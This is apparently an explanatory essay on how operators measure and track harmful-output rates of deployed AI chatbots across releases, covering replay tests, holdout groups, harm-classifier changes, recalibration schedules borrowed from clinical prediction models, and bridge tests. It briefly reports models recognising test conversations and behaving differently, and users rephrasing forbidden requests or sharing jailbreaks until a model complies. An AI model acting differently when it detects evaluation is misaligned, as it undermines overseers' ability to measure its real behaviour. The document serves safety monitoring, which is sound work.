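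The system also affects its own traffic, because users adapt to the answers they get. Suppose some users try a forbidden request up to five times, rephrasing it each time, and stop when they succeed. The old version complies with 20% of attempts and the new one with 10%. On the new version, these users make about 4.1 attempts each and get 0.41 harmful outputs. Replaying those attempts on the old version gives 0.82 harmful outputs per user, which implies a 50% reduction. But on the old version users would have succeeded sooner and stopped, with 0.67 harmful outputs each, so the actual reduction among these users is 39%.

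Replaying one reply at a time also can't show how a conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments on forecasting overall rates, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat, but it is weak evidence about the small group of users who keep trying to get harmful replies.

Agents, which act through software tools, are harder still, because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes feeding the recorded tool results to a different model, which requires no live calls. This works until the other model takes a step that has no recorded result.

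During a replay, letting the model act on live systems could cause the harm the replay is meant to measure. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time. A GPT-5.4 model was shown pairs of real and simulated conversations and picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions, some from GPT-5.4 and some from an early GPT-5.5, on both models. The rate of serious misbehaviour was 0.01% for each. Rates between 0.5 and 1.5 per 10,000 round to that figure, so one model's rate could still have been almost three times the other's.

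### What OpenAI's releases show

Williams and colleagues report live harm rates before and after three releases, along with replay results. Their replays run the new model on the old model's requests, which puts them in a different cell of the table above. The table below shows four of their results per 100,000 turns. They do not define the first replayed figure in each pair, but it is presumably the rate for the old model replayed on its own traffic.

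| Release | Harm | Live rate, before and after | Same requests, old and new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 (×3.3) | 12.2 → 20.2 (×1.7) |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 (×1.7) | 56.2 → 37.8 (×0.7) |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 (×2.2) | 14.3 → 25.1 (×1.8) |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Help with violent crime | 24.9 → 15.9 (×0.64) | 26.2 → 15.9 (×0.61) |

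Help with violent crime fell by almost the same factor on identical requests as it did in live traffic, so the model probably accounts for nearly all of the fall. Hateful output after GPT-5.2 rose 1.8-fold on identical requests, and traffic and replay error together account for the remaining factor of about 1.25 in the live increase. Sexual content rose in live traffic but fell on identical requests. To explain that difference, changes in traffic alone would have had to raise the rate 2.5-fold, and an inaccurate replay seems at least as likely.

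For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate the effect of traffic from replay error because they also replayed the model on its own traffic after release. Both replays used the same model and pipeline, so any difference between them came from the requests or from chance. The largest difference in any category was about 2.5-fold, and most of the biggest forecasting errors came from the replay conditions rather than the traffic. If nearly all of that 2.5-fold difference came from the requests, traffic can change a harm rate between releases by more than the doubling that many charts are designed to detect.

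### Keeping some users on the old version

An operator can avoid replay error by keeping a random share of users on the old version after a release. Both groups then send live requests in the same weeks, and each user reacts to only one version's answers. The operator has to assign users rather than single requests, because a user refused by one version could otherwise try the same request on the other.

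The comparison measures the combined effect of a version and the behaviour it provokes in users, which is usually what an operator wants to know. It goes wrong if the groups influence each other, for example when people find a jailbreak on the new version and share it with users of the old one. The old version also has to keep its original instructions, filters and tools. OpenAI's system cards note that their figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch, so a model may not be a fixed reference even if its name has not changed.

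Keeping an old version running uses hardware and exposes users to whatever faults the new one was meant to fix. Once the operator, or the company that supplies the model, retires the old version, later comparisons have to go through an intermediate version, and each step adds error.

### Frozen request sets

A frozen request set is a sample of past requests that the operator stores and runs on every new version. The operator doesn't need to keep the old system, as long as the old grades remain comparable. The set measures r(new, then) − r(old, then), so in the 1.0-to-1.8 example it would show a rise of 0.2, while current users experience a rise of 0.4. It can't measure harm on kinds of requests that first appeared after the operator froze it.

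Replaying older conversations gives less accurate estimates of live harm rates. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, on three GPT-5 models. Their estimates missed the live harm rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Replaying the old chats still identified the safer of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

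Frozen test sets also become less useful over time, because developers train against the failures they find. On one OpenAI test of known attacks hidden in data from connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.4 scored 0.998, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can show a new fault but no further improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the test came from the same data OpenAI used for training, so a high score doesn't show resistance to new attacks.

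A set made up only of hard requests also leaves out the ordinary requests where a new fault may appear. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced no extremist output on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were taken from past traffic that had caused failures. In live traffic, their rates of extremist output were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000, respectively. Among 13 cases in which a live harm rate changed by at least half, tests on the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7, and replays of ordinary traffic did so in 12.

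The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed traffic. A frozen sample of real conversations should therefore avoid most of this problem while the sample is recent.

### How many requests a comparison takes

To tell harm rates p₁ and p₂ apart with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

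n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. For 1.4 and 1.8 per 10,000 this gives about 1.6 million per group, with roughly 220 harmful outputs from the old version and 280 from the new one. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million conversations across all four of their deployments.

A replay can need fewer requests because both versions answer the same ones. If half the requests that draw harm from the old version also draw it from the new one, about 880,000 requests are enough, each answered twice. With a retained group, the new version's users supply plenty of data, so the wait depends on the old group. If that group is 5% of users, it needs about 730,000 graded requests, which takes 15 days for a service that grades a million a day across both groups. If each harmful user succeeds five times, the repeated events carry less information and the wait rises from 15 days to 73.

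Regenerating 1.6 million replies would take a large service little computing. At a service with a hundred million similar requests a day, it would use 1.6% of one day's capacity, plus whatever grading requires. *FIRE* (2026) describes a recommendation service whose isolated test servers handle billions of replayed requests a day with under 1% of the corresponding live capacity. More than 200,000 test processes crashed there in 90 days without directly affecting the live ones. Without isolation, replayed requests can reach shared databases or tools and disturb real users.

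Oversampling risky requests reduces the number further. Suppose a classifier flags a share a of the traffic, and those requests produce a share b of the harm. With the best division of the sample between flagged and unflagged requests, the operator needs only this fraction of the original number:

(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))²

The table applies this standard sampling formula to the 1.4 and 1.8 example.

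| Share of traffic flagged | Share of harm in flagged requests | Share of sample to take from them | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flagging | n/a | n/a | 1.6 million |
| 10% | 80% | 40% | 790,000 |
| 2% | 80% | 22% | 510,000 |
| 2% | 95% | 38% | 200,000 |

The operator then has to weight each result to match its share of real traffic. Without the weights, the old version's rate in the third row would come out about nine times too high. A harmful output from an unflagged request counts about 14 times as much as one from a flagged request, so a few such outputs can change the estimate a lot. Dropping the unflagged requests would remove that noise, but it would also hide any fault that affects requests the classifier doesn't flag.

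Williams and colleagues propose sampling of this kind for rare harms but have not yet used it. OpenAI has announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents a related method for requests that rarely draw a harmful reply. The method samples replies from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, where harm is common, and corrects for the difference between those versions and the original.

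### Holdout groups in medicine

Refitting a risk score that doctors act on can make it worse. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to patients with high scores, so a score refitted to those patients' outcomes would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. Doctors who trusted the refitted score would then treat too few people.

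As a remedy, Liley and colleagues suggested in 2021 that analysts refit the score only to a holdout, a random group of patients who get ordinary care without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed the idea. Refitting to patients who were scored but not treated doesn't work, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. A larger holdout gives a more accurate score but leaves more patients without the score's benefit.

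In a simplified version of this trade-off, each of the n held-out people bears one unit of loss, and everyone else in a population of N bears a loss proportional to the score's typical error, which falls as 1/√n. The total, n + N/√n, is smallest when n grows as N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large needs a holdout only four times as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss also grows as N^(2/3) under their more general assumptions. They find that a holdout generally beats both keeping the old score and refitting it to treated patients, if real risks drift and the score is useful enough to change outcomes.

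The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that it disadvantages the held-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives give everyone an inaccurate score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) adds that the patients who would be harmed most by having no score would also be harmed most by a bad one. Asking for volunteers partly answers the objection but may produce an unrepresentative group, and holding people out without consent may damage trust in the health system.

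In the earlier example, an AI operator's stricter filter cut the harm rate of risky requests from 100 to 50 per 100,000, so a refitted risk model would record their risk as 50. Letting a random 100,000 risky requests bypass the filter would produce about 100 harmful outputs, which is enough to estimate the unfiltered risk to within 10% but 50 more than the filter would have allowed. Rerunning the requests without the filter in a test environment would avoid releasing those extra harmful outputs.

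A holdout of this kind protects the risk model, but it doesn't supply r(old, now) because the held-out requests still go to the current AI model. If that model has deteriorated, the holdout's harm rate rises too.

### When the harm classifier changes

All these comparisons assume that one fixed classifier grades every output. When the operator replaces the classifier, overlap scoring converts the old baseline. Both versions label the same outputs, and the operator multiplies the expected risks by the ratio of their counts. If the old classifier flags 120 outputs in a sample and the new one flags 150, with 110 in common, the ratio is 1.25. Its relative error is about 5%, compared with 12% if each classifier had graded a different sample, because random variation in the number of outputs flagged by both largely cancels out.

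The ratio can mislead if the extra flags are false alarms on harmless outputs, which don't increase when real harm does. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the new classifier adds 5 false flags, giving a ratio of 1.5. For another product with a true rate of 40, multiplying by the ratio gives an expected 60 flags per 100,000, but the classifier will flag only 45. The expected rate is a third too high, so the product's chart will be slow to detect a deterioration. Separate ratios for low-risk and high-risk requests would show the problem, as would human review of the 50 outputs on which the classifiers disagreed in the example.

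The ratio may also differ between the two AI versions. If it is 1.25 on the old version's outputs and 1.6 on the new version's, the new version may be producing a kind of harm that the old classifier missed. Converting the baseline with 1.6 would then hide a real deterioration. The operator should calculate the ratio on stored outputs from the baseline period, or regrade all of those outputs with the new classifier. Similarly, when OpenAI's graders changed, it recalculated GPT-5's scores on the challenging prompts so that they could be compared with later models.

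Two published harm rates may not be comparable if the old and new measurements don't overlap. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would break its harassment policy. In July, it put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 in 100,000 and found no significant change from GPT-5.5, so its new estimate for GPT-5.5 must also have been close to 8.6. Different traffic may explain some of the gap, but OpenAI also says it had changed its simulation pipeline too much to check the April forecast fairly. If a chart kept 56 as its expected rate while the new pipeline counted the harm, the measured rate would have to rise more than ninefold before the chart's sum began to climb.

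## When should the model be recalibrated, and what should each update require?

An operator should update the risk model when there is evidence of why its expected risks are wrong. Changing their overall level needs the most evidence, because the chart tests that level. Clinical studies of updating schedules favour frequent small corrections to the level, but they judge a schedule by how well the updated risk model predicts outcomes, and a risk model adjusted to fit a deterioration predicts very well. An AI service that releases a new model every few weeks should therefore change the chart's reference much less often than it changes its AI model.

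### Three triggers

The simplest approach is to update the model on fixed dates. The developers of the QRISK heart score now update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Fixing the date in advance prevents anyone from bringing an update forward to silence an alarm. But a fixed schedule delays correction too long when a model goes wrong quickly and wastes work when nothing has changed, according to Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*.

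A known event, such as a release or a new market, gives the operator a likely cause before any harm data arrive. Different events call for different updates:

| Event | What to update | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| New harm classifier or definition | The level, converted by having both classifiers label the same stored outputs | The effects of the request features |
| New classifier of requests | The feature effects, refitted on the stored Phase I requests with their new labels | The total harm expected on those requests |
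| New product or market | A separate level for the new traffic, once it has enough events | The level for existing traffic |
| New AI model | Nothing until the operator has compared it with the old one | The whole risk model |

The last row differs from the usual practice for prediction models, where a change in the system is a reason to refit. The chart is meant to evaluate the release of a new AI model, and a baseline fitted to that model's outputs would compare the model with itself.

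The third trigger is a test that detects miscalibration. Davis and colleagues maintain a running calibration curve, which compares predicted risk with observed frequency and adjusts with each new outcome. A second procedure checks for growing errors over a recent window whose length adapts to the data. In simulations and case studies, the system detected drift accurately, and each alert included a window of recent data that might suit a refit. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) applied a similar trigger to COVID-19 patients in New York. Every 500 patients, the researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the originals throughout the pandemic's waves.

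### Comparisons of schedules

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared schedules for updating a model of death within a year of a US lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it in several ways on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. The death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2% between the two periods. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, and a slope near 0 means most of the predicted differences between patients are spurious.

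| Update | Values re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly updates | Slope, quarterly updates | Slope, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Level | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Level and spread | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Size chosen by a test | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Quarterly refitting did worst because a quarter contained only about 60 deaths, or four for each value the refit had to estimate. Even when refitted on two years of data, with about 480 deaths, the model had a lower slope than the model that was never updated. Correcting the level gave most of the benefit at every interval.

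The design makes frequent updating look better than it would be in practice. Each update used one quarter's patients and the test used the next quarter's, but the outcome is death within a year, so a hospital could not have made the update in time. AI operators can grade outputs within days, so they have less of this problem.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found a less favourable result for recalibration. They trained a default model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through nine yearly windows, using 1.35 million loans in all. Yearly recalibration fitted a flexible curve to the previous year's defaults, while yearly retraining used the previous three years. The triggered policy acted only when the data had shifted enough, usually in combination with a loss of accuracy. They measured instability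 as the average yearly change in calibration error plus the average yearly change in how well the model ranked borrowers.

| Policy | Mean calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

In the cost column, a recalibration counts as 1 and a retraining as 5. Recalibrating every year reduced the average error but made it vary more. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the flexible curve overreacted to short-term noise. A lag seems at least as likely, because the average window held well over 100,000 loans and each curve was based on the year before the one it applied to.

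These data only weakly support triggered updates. The confidence intervals for instability overlap, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years they used to evaluate it. A neighbouring setting with one fewer recalibration had a lower calibration error, 2.6 points.

Two other comparisons found some updating better than none, but they don't establish a single best method. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) found that a test-based strategy, which mostly chose occasional recalibration, gave better calibration than never updating or refitting every year. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner, 2024) reports that a proactive and a reactive updating scheme for a cystic fibrosis survival model both beat a fixed model over ten years. But HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach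 Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes a simulation on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which retraining lowered a mortality model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rates as low-risk, by 9 to 39%.

None of these studies counted missed deteriorations. A schedule that closely follows a rising death rate scores well whether the rise comes from sicker patients or worse care. The studies are therefore good evidence about how much data an update needs, but poor evidence about when a monitoring baseline should change.

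### Why a calibration alarm is not enough

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a calibration monitor that limits false alarms from repeated testing. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence that the relation between predictions and outcomes has changed, and signals when that measure reaches 20. If the relation never changes, the chance of a signal is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

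The monitor records where each outcome falls in the distribution the model predicted for it, and tests whether newer outcomes fall in different places from older ones. A model that has always been wrong in the same way doesn't trigger it, but any change does, whether the system got worse or the traffic got harder. Refitting the model in response could therefore remove a real deterioration from the chart just as someone detected it.

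In the simulations by Davis and colleagues, the window offered for updating after such an alarm consisted mostly of data from after the drift began. Those data are ideal for updating a clinical score, which should describe current patients, but they are close to the worst sample an operator could choose for a harm chart.

A lack of alarms from Farran's monitor doesn't settle whether to update the model either. After a change, the new outcomes join the sample that later outcomes are compared with, so the change becomes harder to detect if the monitor doesn't catch it early. The monitor would probably miss changes in rare harms altogether. When a harm rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, only one outcome in 10,000 changes. Farran tested the method on a synthetic stream of numerical predictions, where a change shifts a far larger share of the values.

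Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that analysts should look for the cause of miscalibration before they correct it. In their example, a cancer model from Hospital A predicts badly at Hospital B because the two grade tissue samples differently. Recalibrating to B's patients helps if B's grading method is the common one. It does harm if B's method is unusual and other hospitals adopt the recalibrated model, or if B is about to switch to A's method, because the original model will then be right at B too. An AI operator would make a similar mistake by refitting to conditions that will soon change, such as a month of unusual traffic or the labels of a harm classifier due for replacement.

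Swaminathan and colleagues also give real cases in which analysts found a plausible cause of miscalibration. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer partly because doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and so found more cancers. Similarly, a more sensitive harm classifier finds more harms, which can make a risk model underestimate the harm rate on a chart. Swaminathan and colleagues admit that causes are often hard to establish but argue that partial knowledge still helps. For a harm chart, it matters most whether the AI system itself contributed to the miscalibration.

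### From the smallest update to the largest

*Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of prediction models that use blood tests for cancer, describes the usual order of updates, from smallest to largest. The smallest changes only the level of the predicted risks. The next also changes their spread, stretching or shrinking the differences between them. The largest re-estimates the effect of each feature. The table adds what each update can hide from a harm chart. The figures for the level follow from the 1/√D rule, and the figure for the spread is calculated from the earlier example with risks of 10 and 100 per 100,000 and 10% risky traffic.

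| Update | Data it needs | Deterioration it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 harmful events for an error of 10%, 400 for 5% | A rise across all requests |
| Level and spread | 100 events give the spread to within about 9% | Also a rise concentrated in risky requests |
| Full refit | Several hundred events, more with many features | Also a fault confined to one language or topic |

*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) uses a test to choose how much to update a model. The test tended to select a level correction when outcome rates had changed and a refit when the effects of risk factors had changed, and it favoured simpler updates when samples were small. This works well for prediction. On a harm chart, however, a general deterioration can also appear as a uniform rise in the outcome rate, so the test would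 tend to select a level correction, which would hide the deterioration completely.

The level update is therefore the mildest correction for a clinical model but the most dangerous one for a chart. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous bulges in the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease. The model fitted badly because 2.4% of children had the bulges in one hospital cohort and 9.7% in the other, so the researchers corrected only the level. That was reasonable for two different hospitals, but if the rates had come from one hospital in successive years, the same correction would have hidden a fourfold rise.

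A full refit can be safer than a level update if the operator holds the total constant. Suppose a release doubles the harm rate for risky requests, from 100 to 200 per 100,000, and leaves the rate for ordinary requests at 10. If 10% of traffic is risky, the overall rate rises from 19 to 29.

| Update after the release | Expected risk, ordinary / risky | O/E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 100 | 1.53 |
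| Level only | 15.3 / 153 | 1.00 |
| Full refit | 10 / 200 | 1.00 |
| Full refit, scaled to the old total | 6.6 / 131 | 1.53 |

For the last row, the operator refits the model and multiplies all its risks by one factor, so that it predicts the same number of harmful outputs as the old model on a stored sample of Phase I requests. This keeps the excess visible. Fixing the risk of one standard request instead, as Steiner and MacKay do for a standard patient, would not have worked here. If that request is an ordinary one, its risk is 10 before and after the refit, and the refit hides the whole fault.

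The total should move only on evidence from outside the chart, such as a replay of the old system on current requests.

### Conditions for an update

The operator should recalibrate the model only when no alarm is open, because refitting during an investigation destroys the comparison the investigators need. Waiting for a quiet period gives only partial protection, since small rises in the harm rate don't trigger rules that pause updates after abnormal data. If investigators close an alarm without finding a cause, the operator can restart the chart but should leave the model's level unchanged.

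Chance alone can explain a small excess. With 100 expected events since the last update, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) varies by about 10% by chance, so a value of 1.15 needs no other explanation and is no reason to raise the level. A value of 1.3 needs an explanation supported by evidence.

The operator should recompute the control limit with each update, because the new model has its own estimation error. Suppose an accurate model would need a limit of 4.5. Under the run-length formula used earlier, keeping the planned run length with 90% probability requires a limit of about 5.8 if the level is estimated from 100 events and about 5.0 if it is estimated from 400. Keeping the old limit after refitting to a smaller sample would cause more false alarms, which would look like a reason to refit again.

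When the model is updated, the operator has to decide whether to restart the running sum. Suppose the sum is at 3.0, with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5. If harm has really doubled, the chart signals after about 4 more expected events with the sum carried over, and after about 9 with the sum restarted at zero. If harm is at the expected rate, the carried-over sum has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the limit before it returns to zero. The operator can also use the new expected risks to rescore the requests since the sum was last at zero. This keeps the evidence but removes the part that came from the old model's errors, provided the operator didn't fit the new model to the same requests.

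Finally, the operator should keep the old reference in a usable form. Besides the coefficients, a later comparison needs the Phase I requests and outputs, the harm definition, the classifier version, the AI version if the supplier still offers it, and a record of who approved the change and why.

### Bridge tests and the total they allow

Harm can still grow even if an operator meets these conditions at every update, because each new reference may be slightly worse than the last. Lonkar (2026) addresses this in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and memory. As long as the reference stays fixed, a new version is accepted only with evidence that it is worse than that reference by no more than a set tolerance. Even after ten accepted versions, the total worsening allowed is therefore still one tolerance.

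Lonkar requires a bridge test before the reference changes. The test uses fresh data to compare the proposed reference with its predecessor on the same measure and the same kind of requests. The change is allowed only if a lower confidence bound on the difference is within a tolerance fixed beforehand. Lonkar writes that a reference change is "not an administrative reset". The tolerances accumulate with each change, so the total decline since the first reference is at most the sum of the bridge tolerances plus the tolerance for the version now in service.

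For harm rates, it is more natural to set the tolerance as a percentage, and percentages compound. Suppose a chatbot starts at 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, and the operator changes the reference five times, accepting up to 5% more harm each time:

10 × 1.05^5 = 12.8

The five changes, each of at most 5%, together permit a rise of 28%. Five absolute tolerances of 0.5 per 100,000 would add up to 25%. A chart that uses the latest baseline gives at most about 1.4 times the planned alarms, because that baseline is always within 5% of the one before. Against the first baseline, O/E is 1.28 and alarms come about five times as often as planned. If the operator changed the reference with every release, at seven-week intervals, the permitted rate would nearly double after fourteen releases, or just under two years.

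The 28% is a worst case. A reference that is truly 5% worse would usually fail a 5% bridge test, because the confidence bound allows for chance. But to show with 80% power, at a one-sided 5% level, that an equally good version is no more than 5% worse, an operator needs about 5,200 harmful outputs from each version, which means grading 52 million outputs from each at this rate. A 25% tolerance requires about 250 harmful outputs and 2.5 million graded outputs from each. Operators can therefore realistically use only loose tolerances, which is a strong reason to change the reference rarely.

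These figures assume a test designed for rare events. Lonkar's own bounds hold for any score between 0 and 1 and don't take rarity into account, so at this harm rate a 5% tolerance would take more than five trillion graded outputs. The structure of Lonkar's method suits harm charts better than its formulas do. For example, all tests share a single error budget, each later test gets a smaller share, and the count never restarts, so nobody can resubmit a reference until it passes by luck.

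Lonkar also requires a check of the grader on each new version. In simulations where an automated grader overrated new versions by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, a rule that relied on the grader alone accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the rule with a separate check accepted none. The procedure has not yet been tested on a real agent, and the bound fails if the request mix changes between bridges.

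### Planned changes to medical devices

The closest regulatory parallel is at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

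A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In FDA's 2024 text, the protocol section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The agency wants a limited number of changes, specific enough to verify (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a change that departs from the plan can require a new submission, and manufacturers should assess the effects of changes individually and together. Assessing changes together is the regulatory counterpart of a cumulative limit, though without Lonkar's arithmetic.

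The guidance is a recommendation and covers only devices that the agency reviews, so it doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot. It also isn't written for the baselines of monitoring charts. An AI operator could still take a similar approach by writing down, before any result is known, which parts of the risk model may change, what data each change needs and who can refuse it.

### A schedule for a seven-week release cycle

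The plan below is for an example service that releases a new AI model every seven weeks, has a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 and can grade 100,000 outputs a day. The plan keeps one AI version as the reference for about a year. Each day, the service grades 60,000 outputs from live traffic and 40,000 replies that the reference version gives to a replayed sample of current requests. All figures are calculated for this example from the run-length formula and standard sampling theory.

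The service runs two copies of the chart on the live outputs. One restarts at each release, so each version starts with a clean record, and the other never restarts. With R = 2 and limits of about 7.0, the two together give roughly one false alarm a year, before any allowance for estimation error. Each copy takes under 3 days to detect a doubling and about 9 days to detect a 50% rise. A 20% rise takes about nine weeks to detect, longer than any version stays in service, so only the copy that never restarts is likely to detect it.

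| Time | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Week before the release | Runs the new version and the reference on the same recent requests, checks the grader on both, and lists any open alarms |
| Release day | Restarts one chart and changes nothing in the risk model |
| Weeks 1 to 3 | Investigates alarms with the outgoing version still available for replay |
| Week 4 | Makes any change to the harm classifier, after both classifiers have labelled the stored Phase I outputs |
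| Week 6 | If no alarm is open, corrects the level for changes in traffic and recomputes the limits |
| Once a year | Considers a new reference and refits the feature effects |

The correction in week 6 is the only routine change to the level, and it uses no outputs from the current AI model. The operator divides the reference version's replayed harm rate on current requests by its replayed rate on the original Phase I requests. The ratio mainly reflects the change in traffic. Seven weeks of replays contain about 196 harmful outputs. If the operator pools two cycles and the original replay contains 400 harmful outputs, the ratio has an error of about 7%, but the correction lags behind the traffic by several weeks.

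An open alarm in week 6 blocks the correction but doesn't have to block the next release. If the release goes ahead, the operator should keep the old version available, because without it investigators can't tell which version caused the excess.

The yearly change of reference version needs a bridge test with a 25% tolerance. The reference has already answered the replayed requests, so only the proposed successor has to answer them. It needs to answer about 1.3 million, assuming that half the requests that get a harmful reply from one version also get one from the other. Grading those replies takes 13 days of the service's capacity. If the supplier announces an earlier retirement date for the reference version, the operator has to run the test before that date, because afterwards there is nothing to compare the successor with.

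The operator should also cap the total increase across updates. If the cap is 50% above the first reference, an update that uses its full 25% allowance leaves room for a second increase of at most 20%. Once the cap is reached, each new reference must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.
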